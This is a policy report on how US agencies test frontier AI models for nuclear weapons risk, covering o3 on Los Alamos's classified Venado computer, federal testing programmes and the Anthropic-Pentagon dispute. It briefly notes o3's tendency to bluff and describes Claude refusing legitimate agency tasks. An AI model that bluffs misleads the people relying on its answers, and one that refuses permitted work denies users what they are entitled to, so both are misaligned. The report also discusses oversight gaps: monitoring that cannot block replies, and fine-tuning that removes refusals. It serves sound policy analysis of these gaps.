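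Because of secrecy, Hecla could write questions only about obstacles described in the open literature, a limit that biologists mostly do not face. A low score on those questions cannot rule out dangerous help, because the model might still give a useful hint about a secret obstacle, perhaps by connecting public facts whose importance no outsider had noticed. An uncleared tester would be unlikely to ask the question that would draw out such a hint.

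OpenAI's expert panels could not fully solve this problem. Some of the nine experts for o1 had worked for government, but secrecy rules required any who knew classified facts to judge the model as though they did not.

A poor result on open questions is still some evidence, because abilities in related subjects tend to go together. A model that fails at reactor physics probably cannot solve the secret problems of weapon design. Developers can also run an 87-question exam on every new model in an afternoon, which NNSA's specialists cannot do with their own tests. An open exam could therefore help decide which models the specialists should test, but someone would first have to check that it ranks models in roughly the same order as a secret one. NNSA could do this by giving several models both exams and telling the developers only whether the rankings agreed.

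## OpenAI models on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos

In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive evaluation of its models' nuclear risks would need the Department of Energy's help. Within two months it had agreed to install a model at Los Alamos, one of the department's weapons laboratories. Staff there could have carried out such an evaluation, but they received the model mainly for their own research.

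### From the agreement to o3

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced on 30 January that the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos had opened the year before. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it. OpenAI also mentioned that the national laboratories host about 15,000 scientists. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that all 15,000 would have access, which OpenAI had not promised.

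OpenAI did not mention that Venado would become a classified machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that part on the same day.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. They held the weights of o3, a newer model than o1. The story comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, for which Joshua Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026. On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado was running o3 for national security research. (The Department of Energy published nearly the same text but wrote only of "o-series" models.)

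Accounts differ on when Venado moved to the classified network. Los Alamos wrote in August that the move had happened "earlier this year". Vox dates it to August, after scientists had used the system for many kinds of research. If Vox is right, o3 spent about three months on a less secure network before anyone could ask it about weapons. The move cut off scientific projects running on Venado. The laboratory planned two new AI supercomputers for 2026, one for less sensitive science.

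The laboratory's director called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind. That claim covers only OpenAI's reasoning models and this kind of computer. NNSA had questioned Claude in a Top Secret cloud the year before, and Anthropic (2026) claims to have been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and at the national laboratories. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) had offered employees a chat tool since May 2024, but for unclassified questions.

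### What the laboratories wanted it for

Most of the uses OpenAI listed in January were civilian, including work on basic physics, disease, energy and protecting the power grid. OpenAI addressed nuclear security separately, describing the laboratories' work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons around the world. A reader could easily take this to mean preventing the spread of weapons.

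Los Alamos said that one use of Venado was to study how plutonium ages, which matters for warheads that have been in storage for decades. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests, and the laboratory now relies on records of those tests and on simulation to check that its weapons would work. Officials told Vox that they had moved Venado so that they could use it for weapons research. Mike Lang, who runs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped that AI tools could help develop an explosive less likely to go off when dropped, and weapon parts that were cheaper and safer to make. He was speaking about AI at the laboratory generally, so o3 may not have been used for either.

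The only stated use that resembles a safety evaluation concerns biology. Los Alamos wrote that Venado would help ensure "effective guardrails against biological threats". This might mean testing the safeguards on AI models, or something else, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA.

OpenAI and Los Alamos's joint model evaluations were separate from the Venado project. Before the agreement, they had worked with biological laboratories to assess whether OpenAI's most advanced models could help someone create a bioweapon, and Los Alamos had helped assess o1's reasoning. OpenAI expected the new partnership to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

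There is little public sign that the nuclear part followed. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) describes Venado as a research resource and joint evaluations of how scientists can safely use AI in a biology laboratory. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) describes them in much the same way. A nuclear evaluation could have taken place in secret, but OpenAI could probably have said that it happened without revealing anything about weapons, as Anthropic did with NNSA's tests.

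### Who reviews the uses

For the nuclear work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. The promise is hard to assess because OpenAI did not say who would review the uses. If OpenAI does, a private company has some say over which weapons research the government may do with its model. If the laboratory does, OpenAI's researchers may only give advice. OpenAI has not published the review criteria or reported turning down a use.

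The clearances would not settle this, since a cleared researcher still needs a reason to see particular information. OpenAI could review whole projects, approving a study of aging plutonium, for example, without learning any details. But then the reviewer would not know what the scientists later asked, and a project approved for one purpose could gradually shift to another.

A year later, OpenAI described much firmer controls for a different customer, the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that gives the Pentagon access to the models only through a cloud. OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers there, and keeps cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. OpenAI argued that these controls let it verify for itself that the Pentagon was respecting the company's limits, and criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies.

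OpenAI also said it had at first stayed out of classified deployment because its safeguards were not ready. By then o3 had been running on Venado's classified network for six months or more. OpenAI may have meant only military contracts, and it is reasonable to worry less about a research computer used by three laboratories than about a service for the whole Pentagon. But OpenAI had given Los Alamos a copy of the weights to run on a machine the laboratory operates, so this deployment lacked the main advantage OpenAI claimed for the cloud. The Venado contract may contain other protections, but neither party has published it.

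### What the developer can no longer see

On its ordinary service, OpenAI can examine what people ask and change its safeguards when it notices a problem. Venado, however, has no connection to the wider internet. Scientists type questions at their desks much as they would into ChatGPT, but they cannot legally send questions containing Restricted Data to OpenAI's servers. The laboratory can presumably record the conversations, but it has not described any such record or explained whether OpenAI's cleared staff may read it.

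Claude's use at the Pentagon is better documented because the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's products went to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the relevant facts as undisputed. The version of Claude for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring cannot stop or change a reply. Anthropic's usage policy is a contractual promise that the company has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic had earlier told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). These systems are not Venado, and OpenAI may have negotiated better access, but they show that a developer can install monitoring on a classified network without being able to see the results.

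Commercial monitoring would also work badly at Los Alamos, because a classifier like the one Anthropic built with NNSA would flag many of Venado's users for doing their jobs. The laboratory would be more concerned about a cleared employee who uses the model to learn things outside their own work. Part of its protection is physical. Vox's reporter saw tapes of nuclear data that are too sensitive for the laboratory to keep on any accessible network, so a model on Venado should not be able to draw on them.

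Trained refusals cause a similar problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A weapons scientist would run into refusals more often. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the laboratory's o3 refuses less than the public version. In 2026 it said publicly that it would not give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off", but that statement was about a different contract.

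### Getting a warning out

If a scientist noticed that o3 had suggested a sound way around an obstacle that the government keeps secret, that would be the kind of evidence OpenAI's unclassified exams could not produce. The scientist would have to protect the reply, and probably also the fact that it was correct. A cleared OpenAI researcher with a need to know could hear about it but could not tell the uncleared engineers who maintain ChatGPT's safeguards.

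Someone would therefore have to write a version that those engineers could use, and the Energy Department would have to agree to release it. The department did this before, when NNSA turned what it learned from Claude into risk indicators for Anthropic's staff. But NNSA's specialists were testing Claude for that purpose, whereas a scientist who gets a useful answer on Venado will most likely carry on with the research. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has described a procedure for reporting dangerous answers or named anyone to collect them.

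A warning may also apply to the wrong model. A copy on a closed network stays the same until someone replaces it, while OpenAI keeps updating its public service. Vox's reporter visited in January 2026, eight months after o3 was delivered, and described no other OpenAI model there. Vox also describes the old test records as training data for AI. If the laboratory trained its copy of o3 on them, which Vox doesn't quite claim, the copy could output secrets that the public version does not contain. The new weights might themselves be Restricted Data, and OpenAI could not simply take them back to find out what had changed.

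### Does using a model reveal its risks?

OpenAI expected the partnership to lead to wider safety work, which assumes that weapons scientists learn about a model's dangers by working with it. This is plausible because they know which technical problems are hard and can tell when a confident answer is wrong. Over months of real work, they will also ask questions that no exam writer would have thought of. In a comment on *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion of the Vox report, one reader worried about o3's tendency to bluff and hoped that the laboratory would use it only where people could verify the answers. A weapons scientist who catches such a bluff learns that the same answer might mislead an amateur.

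But ordinary use doesn't provide the comparison that an uplift study needs. If o3 lets a Livermore physicist finish a calculation in two days instead of four, it has helped someone who already knows what to calculate and can spot a wrong result. A small group without that training might gain much more, because it has more to learn, or it might gain nothing. Work on aging plutonium also has little to do with the crude devices such a group might try to build.

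The laboratories have shared some of their experience with developers, mostly to make the models more useful. At an event in February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave feedback for developing later systems. According to OpenAI, the problems included calculations for nuclear forensics, which traces where nuclear material came from. Such feedback could improve a model's performance on questions about nuclear materials without anyone considering who else might benefit.

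The agreements under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI, continue in this direction. OpenAI's memorandum of December 2025 provides for exchanging technical expertise and leaves particular projects to later agreements. In July 2026 OpenAI offered trusted laboratory leaders early access to some models, partly so that they could prepare evaluations, though the stated aim was to use the models effectively. Anthropic agreed to work on energy, biology and scientific productivity, and intends to apply what it learns to its tools. It lists the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department. Neither company announced a new test of nuclear risk as part of Genesis.

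### Judging a supplier

Demand for o3 at Los Alamos was overwhelming from the start. Gary Grider, who directs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". A laboratory that depends on a company's model may be a less independent judge of it. If its scientists reported that o3 gave dangerous help, OpenAI might restrict the next version, or NNSA might suspend the project, and the scientists would lose a tool they liked. That risk could keep them from looking for problems that nobody had asked them to find, even if they would report any they knew of.

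Jason Pruet, then head of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, acknowledged the broader dependence on industry in an interview with Dickman (2025), *Q&A with Jason Pruet*. He called partnership with companies "the only possible path" because they were so far ahead, and compared AI to oil and food, which countries cannot let somebody else control. He was talking about national power, not safety tests, but a laboratory that cannot build a comparable model also has few alternatives if it distrusts the one it has.

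The bias may be modest. The laboratory holds the weights on its own machine, so OpenAI probably could not punish a bad report by switching o3 off. Weapons scientists also have good reason to complain about wrong answers, since their calculations depend on correct ones. OpenAI is not the only supplier either, because Livermore has Claude as well.

These points protect the laboratory better from a faulty model than from a dangerous one, because a scientist who gets an excellent answer to a weapons question has no professional reason to complain. The laboratories also need suppliers for the next model. Under Genesis, OpenAI offered participating researchers up to $10 million of computing through its models for $2.5 million, and a laboratory might hesitate to risk losing such an offer.

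NNSA could avoid much of this problem by having people who do not use o3 for their research test it. Its counterterrorism specialists had already written classified questions for Claude, and Venado, which had a copy of o3, could legally receive them. The specialists could have put the same questions to both models and told each company how its model had done. NNSA has not announced such a test.

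## Federal testing programmes from 2023 to 2026

NNSA could test Claude because Anthropic agreed and Amazon already had a suitable computer. Another developer could have refused, and NNSA had no instructions to test later models. From 2023, the White House tried to make such tests a routine part of the government's work. President Biden set up a separate programme for nuclear risks, with deadlines. President Trump's order of June 2026 also set up a classified test, but for hacking rather than nuclear risks.

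### Executive Order 14110

In Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan tools for evaluating AI models, along with testbeds for running them. At a minimum, the tools had to detect nuclear, nonproliferation, biological and chemical threats, as well as threats to energy and other critical infrastructure. They also had to work on models a little more capable than those of the day.

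The department could do this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". The restriction was sensible because testers who try to get weapon designs out of a model could easily appear to be designing weapons. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so Biden asked the department to carry out the plan only as far as its existing funds allowed.

Biden's order also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, the protection of their weights and their red-teaming results. This requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, developers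 had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication. That list did not include nuclear weapons, although the order's definition of a dangerous model did.

Companies also had to give the government reports, but not copies of their models. A developer that had never tested for nuclear risk had nothing to report on the subject, and NNSA gained no right to demand the model for testing.

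### The memorandum of October 2024

A year later, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called CAISI, responsible for unclassified tests of new models before release. These tests covered subjects including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. The memorandum expressly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work and assigned it to the Energy Department. It assigned classified tests of hacking ability to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks.

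Biden gave the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, three deadlines:

| Time allowed | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the means to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it |
| 270 days, then at least yearly | 21 July 2025 | Report to the President |

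All three dates fell after Biden left office.

The programme was much broader than the Claude pilot. NNSA was to have facilities for classified and unclassified tests and could use Restricted Data and secret information about threats. It was to write and update automated tests, and build an interface through which its experts could question a model directly. Automated tests would have eased the shortage of specialists, because a computer can put the same thousand questions to every new model. Experts would still have had to write the questions and follow up on surprising answers.

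Biden also wanted technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely. These were to cover government models, companies' proprietary models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight models are the easiest for NNSA to test, since it can copy the weights onto a classified computer without asking the developer. Testing them also matters most in one respect, because no company can monitor what people do with a downloaded model.

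NNSA was to test models largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or other changes that might improve their performance. Testing modified models would have addressed a weakness in OpenAI's rating of o1, which depended on the released model's refusals. A fine-tuned model may refuse much less, and a state weapons programme that stole or downloaded the weights could fine-tune the model itself.

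The 30-day limit ran only from when NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level". Anthropic and NNSA may have needed about two months between their agreement and the first tests, and a delay like that would not have counted towards the limit. Biden also made the classified tests voluntary for companies, like the unclassified ones.

The memorandum also set out how a dangerous finding would reach the developer. NNSA would share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and the institute would be the government's main contact with the company. This is more than OpenAI and Los Alamos have described for o3. But it put the institute between the weapon specialists and the company's engineers, and neither NNSA nor the institute could pass on Restricted Data.

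The yearly report was for the President alone. It had to summarise every nuclear and radiological evaluation, recommend any corrective action and assess whether the testing methods were adequate. Biden specified that corrective action could include steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. So the White House took seriously the possibility that a model might reveal nuclear secrets. Zhang and Henderson later analysed that possibility as a question of law. The instruction does not show that government lawyers thought a model could itself be Restricted Data.

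The memorandum provided for more classified testing of nuclear risks than of chemical and biological ones. For chemical and biological risks, it called for a roadmap within 210 days and a pilot project within 270. The roadmap had to ensure that nobody mistook the tests for the development of offensive weapons. NNSA had an advantage because it already had the laboratories, the cleared staff and a legal reason to study weapon designs.

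The Department of Energy welcomed its new role. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), which it published the next day, described the department and NNSA as leading efforts to understand and reduce the risks. CleanTechnica (2024) quoted Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, as saying that the government had a responsibility both to evaluate AI's potential impacts and to "harness AI for nuclear and national security missions". The same agency would be testing the models and looking for uses for them, as had already happened with Claude.

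NNSA had already been testing Claude for about six months, so the memorandum did not start this work. It may have been written with the pilot in mind, since it addresses several problems that NNSA and Anthropic would have faced, such as how to install a private company's model on a classified computer.

### What survived January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which ended the companies' duty to report under it. The revocation did not automatically cancel the memorandum, which was a separate directive. But NNSA's first report was due in July 2025 to a President who had discarded the policy behind it, and a directive of this kind has little force if the White House loses interest.

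Some of the work continued, including NNSA's partnership with Anthropic. NNSA's authority over nuclear information comes from the Atomic Energy Act and does not depend on either of Biden's documents. The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed nuclear and radiological weapons among the dangers of advanced models. It put CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, in charge of evaluating national security risks together with agencies that had the relevant expertise. Biden had excluded nuclear risk from the department's responsibilities.

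A partnership with one company falls far short of a facility that can test any developer's model in a month. The best evidence on whether NNSA built such a facility is OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, which still treated nuclear risk as something the company could not fully assess. OpenAI would have had little reason to treat it that way if NNSA were routinely testing each new release. This evidence is only indirect, since OpenAI might have been told not to discuss such tests.

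The Energy Department built at least one testbed, at Livermore. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes a platform called Mjölnir, where utilities, grid operators and researchers can upload a model and attack it to learn how easily someone could manipulate it or make it leak data. They can also compare it with other models. This fits the energy security part of Biden's 2023 order. A utility can use Mjölnir to find out whether a model is safe to connect to the grid, but the platform does not test whether the model could help build a weapon.

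### CAISI and the TRAINS task force

CAISI became the main channel for government testing of AI models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements allow government evaluators to test models before and after release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that they build on earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the number of companies to five.

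By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, or none, so that its staff could see what the models could do.

The agreements also allow tests in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. The Commerce Department set up the task force in November 2024, a month after Biden's memorandum. Its founding members included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, and its subjects included nuclear and radiological security. CAISI is not a nuclear agency, but in principle the task force lets it draw on people with Q clearances at the weapons laboratories, which would otherwise have to negotiate with each developer separately. For example, a Livermore physicist could test a new Gemini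 or Grok model that CAISI had obtained.

Neither Edwards nor The Decoder reports that anyone has done this, or that any of the 40 evaluations concerned nuclear risk. An agreement that permits classified tests does not show that any have taken place. The number of evaluations is hard to interpret because one could be a month of expert red-teaming or an afternoon with one set of questions, and 40 could cover 30 models or five. The Decoder links the expansion to models' rapidly improving ability to find and exploit security flaws, which suggests that much of the recent work was on hacking.

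The agreement with xAI could make the most difference, because the company had said in 2025 that it did not evaluate its models' nuclear or radiological capabilities. TRAINS might change little for Anthropic, which already had an arrangement with NNSA.

CAISI was also looking for ways to test models without either side revealing its data. Edwards mentions a March 2026 partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop such methods. If they worked well enough, NNSA could run secret questions on a company's model without the company seeing the questions or NNSA seeing the weights. This is some way off for Restricted Data, since a secret question remains classified when encrypted. The Energy Department would have to approve the method before anyone could use it outside a classified facility.

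The companies' participation remained voluntary, and the tests centred on models they planned to sell. *After Mythos*, a report on frontier AI and national security by the think tank IAPS, notes that developers usually use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, and calls the testing of these models "voluntary and uneven". This gap in testing probably matters less for nuclear weapons than for loss of control, because the users are the company's own employees. It would matter a good deal if a foreign government stole the weights.

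### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending computer systems. The third section gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

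The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. Trump ruled out using this section to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

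The order mentions neither the Energy Department nor nuclear risk. The agencies in charge may coordinate with others, which could include NNSA, "as appropriate", but the threshold concerns only hacking. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at weapon physics. Such a model is unlikely because the strongest models tend to be strong at most technical subjects, so NSA's threshold would probably cover the models NNSA wanted to see. But the order would then give NNSA access only incidentally, and without the test facilities, deadlines or yearly report that Biden had asked for.

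The order does not take anything away from NNSA either. Its general provisions preserve the authority that departments have by law, and it does not mention Biden's memorandum. Trump seems to have had a different risk in mind.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the framework around the start of August 2026, and the White House kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Hacking tests are therefore now about as secret as NNSA's tests of Claude, although hacking knowledge has no equivalent of Restricted Data.

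Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. The columnist thinks there is not yet much of a test to hide, because private companies know far more about AI safety than the government does. In the columnist's view, the framework mainly gives officials an early look at abilities they may want to use or defend against, and they would keep that private anyway. This may be right about hacking, but it fits nuclear weapons badly, because the government has the knowledge in that field and the companies need help.

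The consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but wants the rules for review to be public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls as an example. For decades, officials published the technical thresholds that brought a product under control, such as encryption key length, but kept their assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a public threshold for review and secret tests.

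Her compromise would suit nuclear testing well. A weapon-builder would learn nothing from a rule that NNSA tests every model above a certain amount of training computation, and Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was already a precedent for such a rule. A threshold based on nuclear knowledge would be harder to publish, because officials would have to describe what a model must know to concern them.

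De Mooy also doubts that the arrangement is voluntary. While officials were drafting the framework, she writes, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. She thinks the companies probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. If so, the government already has considerable power over releases but no published standard for using it, and a company might hesitate to volunteer an embarrassing nuclear finding.

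### What the Federation of American Scientists wants to change

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu identifies two main faults in Trump's order. The NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. The order also contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although trusted partners get the most advanced models before anyone else.

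To correct the first fault, Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. She names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE. The centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. They would assess the models, but cleared officials would still make the final decision. To correct the second fault, she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, to publish criteria for trusted partners. She admits that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. Time may be the harder of the two to find, because access lasts 30 days at most.

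Liu's first complaint applies even more strongly to nuclear tests. The Energy Department decides what is Restricted Data, its agency NNSA writes the questions and marks the answers, and its laboratories use the models for their own research. Her solution applies only in part. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are also federally funded research and development centres, and they are free of the developers' money in the sense she means. But they are the developers' customers, and staff at Los Alamos quickly came to depend on o3. The four centres she names have fewer such ties to the developers, but the country's weapon designers do not work there.

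The laboratories could get round this by checking each other. Livermore exists partly because the government wanted a rival to Los Alamos, and the two have long reviewed each other's weapon designs. One could write the secret questions and the other could mark the answers, without knowing which company's model had given them.

Britain could provide a more independent check. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States and Britain exchange classified information on nuclear weapons, including their design. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs British warheads, therefore has staff who could judge a model's answers without learning American secrets from scratch. Both governments would have to approve the exchange, and the developer would have to let a second government handle its model.

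### The laboratories and a scale of hazards

By the autumn of 2026, several proposals to replace voluntary tests with compulsory ones were circulating. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed continuous testing by government and independent experts, with audits before release. In MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the list of catastrophic risks that NIST's standards would cover includes cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and AI agents escaping from test environments, but not nuclear weapons.

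An unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give the nuclear establishment a much larger role. It mainly proposes a common scale of hazard levels for AI models, each with required safeguards. The Energy Department's national laboratories would help set the levels, along with NIST and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months.

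Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, following the example of federal examiners at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and would check whether the safeguards matched the hazard level. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known risks and could face civil liability for knowingly concealing serious ones.

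The scale is based partly on the Energy Department's hazard categories for its nuclear facilities. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material is in the building, which inspectors can measure, and on what would happen if it got out. An AI model has no comparable quantity, so testers have to assess what it can do, and the result depends on who they are, the questions they ask and the tools they give the model. The proposal's other precedent, the biosafety levels for laboratories, is a little closer, since experts assign those levels by judging how dangerous an organism is.

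The laboratories would help write the scale. The proposal does not specify who would settle disagreements between them and NIST or the intelligence agencies, or whether weapon scientists would test individual models. Testing individual models seems to fall to the examiners, who would need Q clearances to cover nuclear weapons properly and would have to send the model to a laboratory or another approved facility. Biden's memorandum was more practical on this point because it called for both the facility and a way to get models into it.

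Publishing the levels should be easier than publishing test results. The agencies could define the highest nuclear level as significant help beyond what a capable group could find in public sources, and keep the test questions secret. An examiner would then tell the company its level but not the reasons for it. NNSA already did roughly this with its high-level metrics, except that here the level would require a fixed set of safeguards.

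The November elections improved the prospects of such proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that lawmakers from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump had specified in his order that it created no compulsory approval for new models. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees.

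## The 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's products

No law required NNSA to test Claude or required Anthropic to offer it for testing. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, which put the partnership in doubt. He gave the order because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms, not because of anything NNSA had found.

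### The dispute and the rulings

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) traces the dispute to the autumn of 2025, when the company was negotiating to put Claude on a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it largely agreed, except on lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight and mass surveillance of Americans. It had not trained or tested Claude for autonomous weapons and did not think Claude was reliable enough. On surveillance, it argued that Congress had written the existing rules before anyone could imagine what AI would do with the data. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

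The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use the tools it buys. According to R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, argued that federal law already restricted the disputed uses. The Pentagon offered to acknowledge those restrictions in writing, but Anthropic thought the wording had loopholes. There was also a practical worry that a commander might not know before a crisis what a supplier would allow. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, cites a Washington Post report that the talks came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down the missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

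Trump gave his order on social media on 27 February, about an hour before a deadline the Pentagon had set for Anthropic. He told agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon based the label on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

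| Measure | Whom or what it covered | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| The President's order | All federal agencies | Blocked for the time being on 26 March |
| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Military contractors and Pentagon purchases | Blocked on 26 March, struck down on 27 August |
| The designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon's own systems | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

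Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, wrote in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) also quotes her view that the measures seemed designed to punish the company. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim", and Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

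The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for it and that one judge dissented. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was installed. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused, a problem Anthropic had since fixed.

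On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had read a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could cover any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Accounts of the August judgment leave some doubt about whether it struck down the President's order. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, list the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban among the measures Lin permanently struck down, but not the order. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, says her ruling concerned the wider government ban. The D.C. Circuit's decision concerns only the Pentagon, so the designation that survived does not bind NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department.

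### What happened to the nuclear work

Salem, writing for a trade newsletter on nuclear weapons, asked NNSA about the order in the first week. A spokesperson replied that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The department gave The Hill the same answer on 17 March for *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026). During a review, NNSA's specialists could have stopped questioning Claude or could have continued until told to stop.

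Almost three weeks after the order, The Hill found that some agencies still had no formal guidance beyond Trump's post. The Department of Health and Human Services had switched Claude off within hours, and staff lost their chats and unfinished code. The Energy Department moved more slowly, at least in public. The Hill noted that the effect on nuclear weapons research was unclear, but did not report that the research had stopped.

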